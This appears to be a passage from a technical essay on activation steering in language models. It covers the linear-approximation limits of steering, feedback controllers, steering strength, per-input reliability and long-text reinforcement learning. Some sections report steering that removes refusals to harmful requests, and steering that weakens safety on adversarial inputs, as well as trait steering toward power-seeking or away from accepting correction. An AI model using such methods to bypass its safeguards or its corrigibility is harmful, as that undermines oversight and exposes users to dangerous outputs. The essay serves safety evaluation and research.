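In a real model, one can expand the loss on the next token in powers of the steering strength:

L(α) = L(0) + gα + ½cα² + ⅙tα³ + higher-order terms.

Here g is the slope along the steering vector, c is the curvature in that direction, and t is the third derivative, the rate at which the curvature changes. The effect is proportional to steering strength only while the linear term is much larger than the other terms.

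*A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, the May 2026 LessWrong post, calculates a radius of validity from these three derivatives. Setting the combined size of the quadratic and cubic terms to τ times that of the linear term, where τ is the tolerance, gives

α* = (√(9c² + 24τ|g||t|) − 3|c|) / (2|t|).

If g = 1, c = 2, t = 6 and τ = 0.5, the radius is 0.37. At strength 1, the linear, quadratic and cubic terms are all the same size.

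The post tests the formula on eight models with 130 million to 3 billion parameters, including two that are not transformers. It uses 120 inputs per model, seven methods of finding directions, and random directions for comparison. The measured radius is the largest push at which the effect stayed close to linear when the model ran. Among the examples that gave a usable measurement, the predicted and measured radii correlated at 0.49 to 0.80, depending on the model.

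At strength 1, the linearity test failed on a median of 92% of inputs across 43 combinations of model, layer and method, with a range of 52% to 100%. In these small models, then, strength 1 was usually outside the range where the effect is proportional to strength.

Steering may still have worked on the 92% of inputs where the linear approximation failed, since a push can have a large and useful effect that is not proportional to its strength. The radius also shrinks toward zero as the slope does, so the approximation will fail at almost any strength on an input where the direction barely affects the loss. The curvature terms may add little to the prediction of the radius. On Gemma, the three derivatives together clearly predicted the measured radius better than the slope alone, but the other models had too few samples to show the same gain.

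### Using the radius to choose a strength

The calculated radius was a poor guide to steering strength on an unlearning benchmark, where the task is to make a model forget dangerous knowledge while keeping its general ability above a set floor. The standard method, which pushes along ten directions with a fixed strength, succeeded. Replacing that strength with the calculated radius removed less of the dangerous knowledge and lowered general ability below the floor at every tolerance tested.

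The successful strength was 3.1 times the radius at the loosest tolerance and 53.7 times at the strictest. Larger pushes, at 25 to 430 times the radius, also damaged general ability too much. Strength therefore had a useful limit, but it was well outside the region where the linear approximation holds, and the formula could not locate it. The post does not explain why the smaller push did more damage than the standard one.

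The radius did better in a test of personality steering, which tried to make a chat model more evil, flattering or prone to invent facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, rated the radius-based strength above the strongest fixed strength for both effect and coherence on 37 of 45 prompts. A smaller judge model did so on 21. However, the fixed strength was deliberately aggressive, while the radius-based strength was adapted to each input, so a well-tuned fixed strength might have done as well.

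### Attribution patching

The same approximation appears in interpretability research, which tries to explain how a network produces its outputs. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two inputs, copy one component's activation from the first run into the second, and measure how the output changes. Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates each result by multiplying the change in the activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. A single backward pass gives the slopes for all components.

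According to the LessWrong post, attribution patching at strength 1 captured only 23% to 47% of the actual effect across three model families. Similarly, for the step of 1.81 in the sigmoid policy from the first section, the straight line predicted a rise of 3.2 percentage points, 39% of the actual 8.3. Estimates that are consistently too small can still rank components correctly, as influence functions sometimes do with training examples, but the post measured only the size of the estimates.

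### Curvature from a small part of the vector

A small component can give a steering vector high curvature. Suppose a vector of length 1 has a component of 0.2 in a direction with curvature 100, while the rest lies in a direction with curvature 1. The curvature along the whole vector is 0.04 × 100 + 0.96 × 1 = 4.96. Removing the small component shortens the vector by 2% and barely turns it, but lowers the curvature to 0.96.

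*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in language models. The researchers removed the part of each steering vector along the directions of highest curvature. For typical settings, this shortened the vector by less than 3% but reduced its curvature by a median factor of 4 across 36 conditions, and a maximum of 12. When they steered only along the high-curvature directions, behavior moved the wrong way on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the condition.

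This helps explain why ordinary difference-of-means vectors sometimes backfire. It also suggests that some of the curvature is avoidable, since a vector pointing in almost the same direction can have a wider region of validity.

### How similar a layer's slopes are across inputs

Skifstad and colleagues reach a more favorable conclusion about linearity, but they look at one layer at a time. A layer turns one list of numbers into another, and its Jacobian is the table of slopes relating each output to each input. If the layer were exactly linear, its Jacobian would be the same for every prompt.

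One study computed 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, using activations from different prompts, and compared them in pairs. Each pair received a similarity score from 0 to 1, based on the output directions in which the layer responds most strongly. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle layers. For prompts about the same concept, it was about 0.5 in the middle layers. Random matrices served as a baseline, and several other models gave similar results.

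A high score is necessary for a layer to be linear, but not sufficient. The formula cancels overall scale, so two Jacobians score 1 even if every slope in one is twice as large as in the other. It also compares output directions without checking which input directions produce them. A high score therefore shows only that the layer tends to change its output in similar directions across prompts.

### A controller built on the linear approximation

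The controller, A-LQR, is a more practical test of the approximation. It adapts the linear quadratic regulator, a method engineers have used since 1960 to keep a system near a target with little effort. Skifstad and colleagues set a target at each layer for the activation's component along the steering vector. They linearize every layer around the average activations for desirable prompts. They then calculate in advance how strongly to correct a shortfall at each layer, accounting for how later layers pass the correction on.

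During generation, the controller measures the component at each layer and pushes in proportion to the shortfall. If the target is 6, it pushes twice as hard at 4 as at 5, and not at all at 6. A fixed steering vector would add the same amount each time. As with the Lagrangian methods in the robot tasks, measuring the result makes up for some of the error in the approximation.

An accompanying theorem limits how far activations can stray from a reference path. For a single layer, it amounts to

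new deviation ≤ s·(old deviation) + ε + ½L·(old deviation)².

Here s measures how much the controlled layer stretches or shrinks a deviation, ε is the mismatch between the reference path and the layer's real behavior, and L limits the layer's curvature. Suppose s = 0.5, ε = 0 and L = 0.4. A deviation of 1 is then at most 0.7 after one layer and 0.45 after two, but a deviation of 3 could grow to as much as 3.3 and then 3.8. The bound guarantees shrinkage only for deviations below 2.5.

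The theorem requires smooth layers and a value of L that holds over all the deviations that occur. No one knows such a value for a real transformer, so Skifstad and colleagues used the largest one in a sample of runs. In ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, the deviations stayed within the resulting bound at every layer. This supports the approximation but doesn't guarantee the bound, because other runs could have a larger L. On unusual or adversarial prompts, the bound became looser, although the controller's tracking stayed stable.

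The theorem also does not directly cover the steering algorithm, because it describes a controller that corrects the whole deviation from the reference path, while the algorithm responds only to the component along the steering vector. Reaching an internal target also does not ensure the intended behavior. When Skifstad and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B away from refusing harmful requests, refusals fell from 100% to 0%, but the model gave harmful answers to only 14% of the requests. Most of the other responses neither refused nor addressed the question. Steering at every token raised the share of harmful answers to 77%.

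### What the controller gains and costs

On standard test prompts, A-LQR reduced toxic continuations from 5.1% to 0.12% for Llama-3-8B and from 5.6% to 1.1% for Llama-3.1-70B. Activation addition, a simpler method that adds a fixed vector, reduced them to 0.56% for Llama-3-8B, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score from 66% to 48%. With A-LQR, the score was 67%.

Comparing A-LQR with a PID controller that has the same targets but doesn't use the linearized layers shows how much those layers contribute. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B on highly toxic prompts. Word diversity is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and very low values indicate repetitive, incoherent text. Without steering, the model's output was toxic 39.7% of the time, with a word diversity of 0.26.

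| Target strength | PID, toxic | PID, word diversity | A-LQR, toxic | A-LQR, word diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.0% | 0.29 | 19.2% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.19 | 13.2% | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 0.7% | 0.07 | 7.6% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.04 | 3.7% | 0.17 |
| 2.5 | Not reported | Not reported | 1.3% | 0.16 |

The PID controller did at least as well for moderate reductions, reaching 2.7% toxicity with a diversity of 0.19. The linear model of the layers helped mainly near 1% toxicity, where the PID controller's text broke down.

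Strong steering with A-LQR raised Qwen2.5-32B's combined score for truthful and informative answers from 55 to 85 on questions that invite common misconceptions, but it lowered the model's MMLU score from 83% to 75%.

### How both findings can be true

The LessWrong post and Skifstad and colleagues tested some of the same models, including Gemma-2-2B, so the choice of models probably doesn't explain their different conclusions. But they measured different parts of the computation. The post measures how a push affects the loss after passing through all the remaining layers, where small departures from linearity can compound. For example, if a push raises the slope of each layer by 5%, the combined slope after 20 layers is 2.65 times as large. The final step from activations to probabilities would also be nonlinear even if every layer were linear.

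The layer also matters, because the Jacobians agree least in the middle layers, where researchers often steer. Predicting the effect of one fixed push requires a linear model that is right about the whole path, while a feedback controller only needs one good enough to choose a helpful correction, which it can revise at the next layer. The current evidence doesn't show how much each of these differences contributes, so it would help to apply both tests to the same vectors at the same layers.

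### Why the benefit can grow faster than the cost

If the cost of steering grows with the square of its strength, a moderate push can be worthwhile. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, derive this pattern from assumptions about the network's last layer. They let B be the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, and prove that

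B ≥ tanh(Δλα + arctanh(B₀)).

B₀ is the value of B without steering, λ is how far a unit of strength moves the last layer, and Δ is how clearly that movement separates aligned answers from misaligned ones. The bound means that each unit of strength raises the log-odds of an aligned answer by at least 2Δλ. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of an aligned answer to that of a misaligned one.

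For unrelated questions, they assume the push acts as random noise on the scores of the possible answers. Suppose half the wrong answers' scores rise by x and half fall by x. Probabilities depend exponentially on scores, so the total weight of the wrong answers is multiplied by (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2, or about 1 + x²/2. The linear effects cancel, so for small x the loss of accuracy is quadratic.

The following example uses Δλ = 1 and noise of 0.5 per unit of strength, both within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues fitted to their data.

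| Strength | Aligned answers | Correct answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 80.0% |
| 0.2 | 39.0% | 79.9% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 78.0% |
| 2 | 95.9% | 72.2% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 51.5% |

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B and its chat version, steering them toward or away from harmful and racist answers. Alignment followed the predicted S-shaped curve. Accuracy on exam questions and programming problems peaked near zero strength and fell roughly quadratically on either side. A strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse each behavior with a modest loss of accuracy.

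The theory does not require a small push, but its prediction of alignment at any sufficiently large strength depends on λ being constant. This means that the push reaches the last layer in proportion to its strength and keeps separating the answers equally well. The radius study found that this assumption failed for most inputs at strength 1, although it measured the loss instead of the last layer. The fitted values of Δλ were 0.5 to 3, while direct estimates from the last layer were 0.1 to 0.4. Since the theorem gives a lower bound, a stronger effect doesn't contradict it, but it does make the bound a poor predictor of how much strength a behavior requires.

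### When activations stop looking familiar

At high strength, even the intended effect of a steering vector can level off or reverse. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with pairs of completions, one expressing a concept and the other its opposite. It defines preference as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Utility is based on their combined probability, so it falls when the model becomes less likely to give either sensible completion.

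In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, preference rose almost linearly with steering strength at first, then the curve bent and flattened. Utility was highest near zero strength and declined in both directions. Xu and colleagues found similar curves when they scaled the weight changes from fine-tuning up and down.

Their explanation is that training exposes later layers only to activations near a curved, low-dimensional surface called a manifold. A large push leaves the manifold, and later layers no longer interpret the activation reliably. They represent this with a validity factor, D(α), which falls as the activation moves away:

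preference = (aα + b)·D(α) + constant.

Utility has the same form without the aα term. With a = 1, b = 0 and D(α) = 1/(1 + α²/100), the first term is 0.99 at strength 1, 4 at strength 5, 5 at strength 10 and 4 at strength 20. Pushing the vector beyond strength 10 weakens both the concept and the model's general competence.

These formulas explain more than 90% of the variation in the measured curves in all but one case. However, the preference formula has nine adjustable constants and could fit many smooth curves of this shape. The validity factor comes from fitting the outputs, not from measuring how far activations had moved from the manifold. The rescaling example at the start of this section involves no manifold, yet the concept in it also levels off while other information shrinks.

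The account did lead to a useful method, in which Xu and colleagues trained steering vectors to raise preference while keeping both completions likely. On AxBench, a steering benchmark, Gemma scored 0.50 out of 2 without steering, 1.06 with a difference-of-means vector and 1.65 with the new vector. The best earlier trained vector scored 1.56, so most of the gain over the difference-of-means vector came from training, which earlier methods already used.

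### Finding the usable range

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyzes difference-of-means steering in a simplified model of next-token prediction and recommends choosing the strength in two stages. Developers would first find the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, for instance because it no longer depends on the prompt. They would then choose the lower strength that expresses the concept most while keeping the loss of text quality within a set limit. This method uses direct measurement instead of a calculated radius, and it would have suited the unlearning task.

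The range of usable strengths depends on the vector. *Genesis Steering* (2026) gives results for vectors that make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse requests, each built from a different set of training examples. At strength 8, a vector built from examples at one end of a ranking produced refusals on 99 of 100 prompts, but 37% of the outputs were degenerate. A vector built from the 128 examples at the other end produced refusals on every prompt with no degenerate outputs. At strength 4, neither vector produced degenerate outputs, and the refusal rates were 64% for the first and 93% for the second.

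### Rotating activations and following curves

Rotation changes an activation's direction but not its length. In the two-number example, strength 1 corresponds to a turn of 45 degrees and strength 10 to a turn of 84 degrees, so a tenfold increase in strength adds only 39 degrees. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that models mostly kept their benchmark scores as their activations were rotated through a full circle in steps of 10 degrees, though accuracy dropped in some ranges of angles. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) finds that the concepts it tested lie mainly in an activation's direction, but it treats length as a second setting because length also affects the result.

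Some concepts need a steering path that follows the shape of their activations. A language model's activations for the days of the week form a loop, and a straight line between two days cuts across it. If the loop were a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday would be only 0.22 from the center, away from every day's activation.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared steering along a straight line with steering along a curve in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps along each path. The model's answer passed through the days in order along the curve, but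 on the straight line probability jumped between days that are not neighbors.

They also measured how far the model's output probabilities strayed from those it produces without steering, added up over the path.

| Task | Straight line | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The straight path was on average 2.8 times as unnatural as the fitted curve. In a reverse test, Wurgaft and colleagues searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs, and the paths they found resembled the fitted curve more than the straight line. This is good evidence that straight paths cause unnatural outputs in these tasks. But the concepts in these tasks have a known order, and both paths end at a natural activation. Safety traits such as honesty may have no such order, and ordinary steering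 often pushes beyond any activation the model normally produces.

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies a curved steering method to behavioral traits. The method maps activations into a new space using products of their entries, calculates the difference of means there, takes a straight step, and maps the result approximately back. The step is usually curved in the original space. The method also restores the part of the activation that the mapping left out.

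The table gives the largest change each method achieved. For the first four traits, this is the increase in the probability of choosing the matching answer, in percentage points. For the others, it is the increase in a judge model's score out of 100.

| Trait | Phi-3.5-mini, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Llama-3.2-1B, linear | Llama-3.2-1B, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
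| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humor | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |

The curved method did better than a straight push in 10 of the 16 comparisons, worse in five and the same in one. Seven of the 10 wins were among the eight multiple-choice results and only three among the eight open-ended ones, so it is not a general replacement for a straight push. The figures also don't show how much each method reduced the model's general ability, and the method that did better may simply have pushed the model farther from its normal behavior.

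## Whether steering holds on inputs unlike those it was built from

A steering vector is an average over examples, but it is applied to one input at a time. The slope of the output along the vector differs between inputs, so adding the vector may work for the average example but leave the output for another input unchanged, or change it in the wrong direction. This can happen even when the added vector is small enough for the linear approximation to be accurate on both.

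### How averaging hides disagreement

Suppose an activation is a single number. For two thirds of the prompts, the activation for the desired answer is 2 higher than the one for the undesired answer, and for the other third it is 2 lower. The average difference is +2/3, so steering with it moves a third of the prompts the wrong way. Collecting more examples wouldn't help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the same average.

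Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found signs of this cancellation in Llama-2-7B-Chat. For most of the 36 behaviors he studied, a vector built from 150 pairs of examples was almost identical to one built from 500, so a shortage of data was not the main problem. The individual differences were about twice as long as their average for the behaviors that responded best to steering, and more than four times as long for those that responded worst.

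If all the differences have the same length, their average cosine similarity to the steering vector is 0.5 when the ratio is 2 and 0.25 when it is 4. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors.) The lengths varied by a similar proportion for every behavior, so variation in direction is a more likely cause of failure than variation in how far each input needs to move.

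### The share of inputs that move the wrong way

Early studies of steering mostly reported averages. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic measurements for individual inputs. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as flattery, willingness to accept correction and short-sighted pursuit of reward. For each question, they measured the log-odds of the desired answer against the undesired one at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a line to the results. A negative slope means that steering had the opposite of its intended effect. On several sets, almost half the inputs had negative slopes.

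Part of the variation came from the question format. Tan and colleagues had randomized which letter marked the desired answer, but the vectors still worked better when it was A for some traits and B for others. This bias affects how much steering changes the answer, so correcting for a model's initial preference for one letter wouldn't remove it. The bias explained much of the variation for some traits and very little for others.

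Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) later studied Llama-2-7B-Chat in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* and found that steering shifted the model the wrong way on about a third of test inputs. The share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behavior. These figures count every shift in the wrong direction, however slight, and many would not have changed the model's answer.

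The test questions in both studies resembled the ones used to build the vectors. Tan and colleagues therefore added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait. The traits that responded best to steering under the original prompts tended to respond best under the changed ones, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but the average effect was smaller. Vectors also transferred somewhat less well when the instruction had changed the model's unsteered behavior more. This is a drawback for alignment, where the aim is often to produce behavior that a model doesn't normally show.

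Tan and colleagues point out that successful steering on familiar inputs is evidence only of local linearity. Steering works reliably on new prompts only if the same direction works throughout activation space.

### Predicting which behaviors a vector can steer

Braun and colleagues found that two measurements of the training examples predict how well a vector will work. One is the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the vector. The other is how well the vector separates the two classes of examples, measured as the distance between the class averages along the vector divided by the typical spread within a class. Higher values of either were associated with larger effects and fewer inputs moving the wrong way.

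*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) extended the test to six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 datasets covering personality, truthfulness and safety. The best predictor of the average steering effect was the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two classes, with a correlation of 0.69 to 0.82 depending on the model. Agreement of directions did nearly as well, at 0.63 to 0.82. In artificial data with a known true direction, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the steering vector matched that direction.

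High agreement among the differences doesn't ensure good steering, however. Braun tried seven ways of writing the training prompts. Adding instructions for or against the behavior made the differences agree more closely, but no type of prompt consistently steered better than the others. The shared instructions may have made the differences more alike for reasons largely unrelated to the behavior.

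Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, uses a different predictor, which also helps to choose the layer. It applies the model's final readout, the step that turns activations into word scores, to the activations at an earlier layer and records how often the correct answer scores highest. The rationale is itself a linear approximation, that the readout of a steered activation is roughly the readout of the original plus the readout of the vector. Across 24 pairs of concepts and five models, the highest accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Models were easy to steer on which continent a place belongs to and almost impossible to steer on whether a number is odd or even.

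These strong correlations came from concept pairs with closely matched prompts. Across five more varied tasks, the correlation was only 0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero with so little data. All the tasks had one-word answers, so the result may not hold for traits such as honesty.

Choosing vectors with these predictors can help developers avoid the worst ones, but a substantial error rate would remain. For the six behaviors that responded best in Braun's tests, between 9.5% and 22.5% of inputs still moved the wrong way, depending on the training prompts. He picked those six by their measured results, so a predictor would be unlikely to find a better set. Braun tested on random samples from the same datasets that supplied the training examples, as did Bhattarai and Alhanai. The correlations under changed prompts suggest that a good choice of vector would partly carry over to new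 types of input, but they aren't a direct test of the predictors.

### Safety on requests outside the familiar set

Steering can achieve its aim and still damage a related behavior. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé studied steering that makes models less likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They compared five methods on four models, using versions of the methods designed to preserve refusals of truly harmful requests. They then measured safety on ordinary harmful requests and on harmful requests written to get around a model's safeguards.

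The table gives the percentage of responses that a safety classifier judged harmless and the range of changes across the five methods, in percentage points. The last column gives the gain in answers to harmless requests.

| Model | Ordinary harmful requests, before | Change | Hostile inputs, before | Change | Harmless requests answered, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | −10 to +1 | 55 | −30 to −19 | +4 to +10 |
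| Qwen-2.5-7B | 88 | −3 to +5 | 60 | −18 to −5 | +4 to +10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95 | −8 to +1 | 92 | −15 to −8 | +16 to +32 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 92 | +4 | 60 | −16 to −10 | +9 to +18 |

Safety on hostile inputs fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, while it usually changed little on ordinary harmful requests. Most methods also largely preserved accuracy on general knowledge and mathematics. A developer who tested only ordinary harmful requests and general ability would have approved many of these steering vectors.

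Goyal and Daumé suggest that the model represents hostile inputs much as it represents harmless ones, so a push toward answering harmless requests affects both. A simpler effect may also contribute. If steering lowered the log-odds of a safe response by 1 on every input, a safe-response rate of 97% would fall to 92%, but a rate of 55% would fall to 31%. The difference-of-means vector on Llama-3.1-8B produced drops of 4 and 28 points, close to the 5 and 24 expected from a uniform shift. On that model, then, steering may have caused a similar shift on ordinary and hostile requests, but the shift was less visible on ordinary ones because the model was so far from answering them. A uniform shift can't explain the results for Gemma, where steering improved safety on ordinary requests and reduced it on hostile ones.

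### Refusals that spread to harmless requests

Steering toward refusal has the opposite side effect. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) began with 50 harmful requests that each of four models had answered. They steered the models to refuse, then tested each request along with 19 harmful variants, including paraphrases and translations, and 10 harmless neighbors. Half the neighbors kept the form of the original request, and half reused its alarming words.

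A fixed refusal vector raised the refusal rate on the harmful versions from 18–40% to 87–96%. But it also cut the share of similar harmless requests that the models answered from at least 97% to 28–67%. The vector had generalized to the wording and form of the requests as well as to their harmful purpose.

One way to limit such effects is to choose a push that disturbs other features less. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define collateral damage as the average squared change along features other than the target. For an original activation h and a steered activation x, it equals

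(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h),

where Σ records which directions the features occupy. Among all activations with the same length as h and the desired alignment with the target, their method selects the one with the least damage. Since no one can list every feature, they estimate Σ from the model's activations on ordinary text. A change then costs more in directions where those activations are usually large.

On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this measure of damage correlated with accuracy on each of six benchmarks, with correlations stronger than −0.9. At the same steering success, the method improved accuracy by up to 20% over adding a fixed vector. But Σ is an average over reference text, so it may give little protection to features that matter mainly on unusual inputs. General benchmarks can also miss the kind of damage Canesse and colleagues found. One of their methods lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score by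 only 0.07 points but reduced answers to harmless neighbors by 26 points.

### Adjusting the push to each input

That method, CAST, applies the refusal vector only when a prompt's activations match a learned pattern. AdaSteer varies the strength according to how harmful the prompt appears, and AlphaSteer learns a correction constrained to have little effect on ordinary prompts. The table gives the percentage of harmful versions refused and then the percentage of harmless neighbors answered.

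| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.1 / 98.6 | 32.2 / 99.2 | 31.2 / 97.1 | 18.2 / 98.8 |
| Fixed vector | 95.6 / 66.8 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 |
| CAST | 82.5 / 82.4 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 58.5 / 76.8 |
| AdaSteer | 87.9 / 84.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.6 / 86.7 |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5 / 94.2 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 |

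Adapting the steering to the input recovered much of what the fixed vector had lost. On Qwen, AlphaSteer restored 27 of the 32 lost points on harmless neighbors and lost only 3 points on harmful requests. On Gemma, AdaSteer restored 58 of the 70 lost points and matched the fixed vector on harmful requests. But on Llama, every method lost at least 23 points. AlphaSteer's loss came mainly from harmless requests with the same form as the harmful ones, so its correction probably depends partly on form. This test is more demanding than a random split because it examines specific types of input near the boundary between harmful and harmless.

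The direction of the push can vary too. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, train a quadratic classifier to score activations for a concept and steer up its slope. The score and its slope are

f(x) = xᵀWx + wᵀx + b and 2Wx + w.

A linear classifier has no W, so its slope is the same everywhere and steering adds the same vector to every input. For a single number x with f(x) = −(x − 3)², the slope is 6 − 2x. Adding 0.25 times the slope moves 0 to 1.5, 2 to 2.5 and 4 to 3.5, all closer to the maximum at 3. A fixed push of 1 would move 4 to 5, farther from the maximum.

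The quadratic correction is affine, meaning a linear function of the activation plus a constant. Developers can therefore merge it into the weights of a neighboring linear layer without slowing the model. Zhu and Khalili prove that no smooth classifier of higher degree has this property. Researchers often steer on the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, where an exact merge generally isn't possible.

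They also measured how much adapting to the input helped by comparing the method with a frozen version, which used the same classifier but applied its average direction to every input. On questions about common misconceptions, Llama-2-7B's combined score for truthfulness and informativeness was 20.4 with the adaptive version and 13.5 with the frozen one. An ordinary difference-of-means vector scored 18.8, so the adaptive version improved only slightly on the simplest method.

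Those questions all came from one dataset. A test of refusal steering on three types of hostile input that were not used to build the vectors gives a better idea of how steering performs on new types. The attacks succeeded 9%, 4.0% and 1.0% of the time with the quadratic method, and 10%, 7.8% and 1.0% with difference of means. Spherical Steering, a competing method, reduced the success rate for the first type to 0%. On these inputs, the quadratic correction had at most a modest advantage.

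The adaptive version could also do harm far from the training examples. In directions where desirable examples vary more than undesirable ones, the fitted quadratic pushes activations away from the center, with a push that grows with distance. An unfamiliar input could therefore be pushed harder than any example used to fit the classifier. Comparing the adaptive and frozen versions on entirely new types of input would show whether this harm outweighs the benefit of adapting.

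### Tests that would support an assurance

An assurance about a steered model should specify the types of input it covers, and the evidence should include types that weren't used to choose the vector, layer or strength. For each type, testers would run the model with and without steering on the same inputs, then report the average effect and the share of inputs on which steering moved the model's behavior the wrong way. If steering fails on none of 300 randomly chosen inputs of one type, the failure rate for that type is probably below 1%, but this result isn't evidence about other types.

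Testers also need to measure the behaviors that steering should not change. For a vector that increases refusals, these include answers to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in form or wording. For a vector that reduces refusals, they include refusals of harmful requests, both ordinary and adversarial. When a model almost always responds safely, changes in the log-odds of a safe response would reveal a loss of safety margin that the percentage of safe responses might not.

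Hostile inputs need to be evaluated separately because an attacker can search for ones that defeat the steering, so a low average failure rate offers limited reassurance. Developers could tune a steering vector on known attacks, but Goyal and Daumé warn that the improvement may not extend to new ones. A more convincing test would hold out whole families of attacks and let testers search for failures in the steered model itself.

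## Large training runs on long text outputs

In reinforcement learning on long text, the error of the first-order approximation can grow with the length of the response. A model working on a hard mathematics problem may write tens of thousands of tokens and receive a single reward at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training must use that one reward to adjust the probability of every token.

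### From one reward to thousands of tokens

Let μ be the policy that sampled a response and π the policy that training is updating. The expected reward of π is the average, over responses from μ, of

R · ρ₁ρ₂⋯ρ_T,

where R is the response's reward, T is its length in tokens and ρ_t is the importance ratio of token t. This formula is exact, but the product varies enormously between responses. A thousand ratios of 1.01 multiply to about 21,000, and a thousand ratios of 0.99 multiply to 0.00004, so a few responses can dominate a batch.

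In the approximation by Zheng and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, the two-token product 1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₁δ₂ becomes 1 + δ₁ + δ₂, where each δ is a ratio minus 1. Doing the same for T tokens gives an objective that, apart from a constant, is the average of

R · (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ⋯ + ρ_T).

The gradient of this token-level surrogate weights each token by the reward times that token's own ratio, whereas the exact gradient weights every token by the reward times the product of all the ratios. The two gradients agree when π and μ are identical, because every ratio is then 1. Like the surrogate in TRPO, this one leaves out how changing early tokens affects which later text the model reaches.

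### How large the dropped terms can be

Suppose π makes each of a response's 4,096 tokens 0.1% more likely. The product of the token probability ratios is about 60, but the first-order approximation gives 5.1. The approximation leaves out the pairwise terms, which alone add 8.4 (8.4 million pairs of tokens, each contributing a millionth). The exact gradient would weight each token by about 60 times the reward, while the surrogate weights it by 1.001 times the reward.

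The error is much smaller when the deviations have different signs. If half the tokens become 0.1% more likely and half become 0.1% less likely, the product is 0.998 and the approximation is 1. On samples from μ, each token's ratio averages exactly 1, so some cancellation is normal. If the deviations were independent with a typical size of 0.001, the approximation would usually be off by about 0.003. If their typical size were 0.03, their sum would typically be around 2 or −2, and the approximation would fail again.

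### Numerical differences and stale samples

Zheng and colleagues split each token's ratio into two factors. One compares the probabilities that the training software and the sampling software assign to the token under the old weights. The other compares the token's probabilities under the new and old weights, both computed in the training software.

The first factor differs from 1 because developers generate text with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. Two programs that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore produce slightly different probabilities. Sampling at lower precision than training widens the gap.

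The second factor reflects staleness, meaning that the samples come from an older version of the policy. Developers often split one large batch of responses into several smaller ones and update the model after each, so the last update uses samples from a policy several versions old. Asynchronous systems increase staleness further by generating responses while training continues, and several versions of the model may contribute to one response.

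Better numerics can nearly remove the first problem. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) reports that switching from BF16 to FP16, another 16-bit number format, virtually eliminates the numerical mismatch. FP16 has a narrower range but rounds more finely. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training run that used one program and one set of weights for both sampling and training. But numerical consistency does not prevent stale samples, as *Router Drift Control* (2026) points out, and the Avalon-M1 run still had them.

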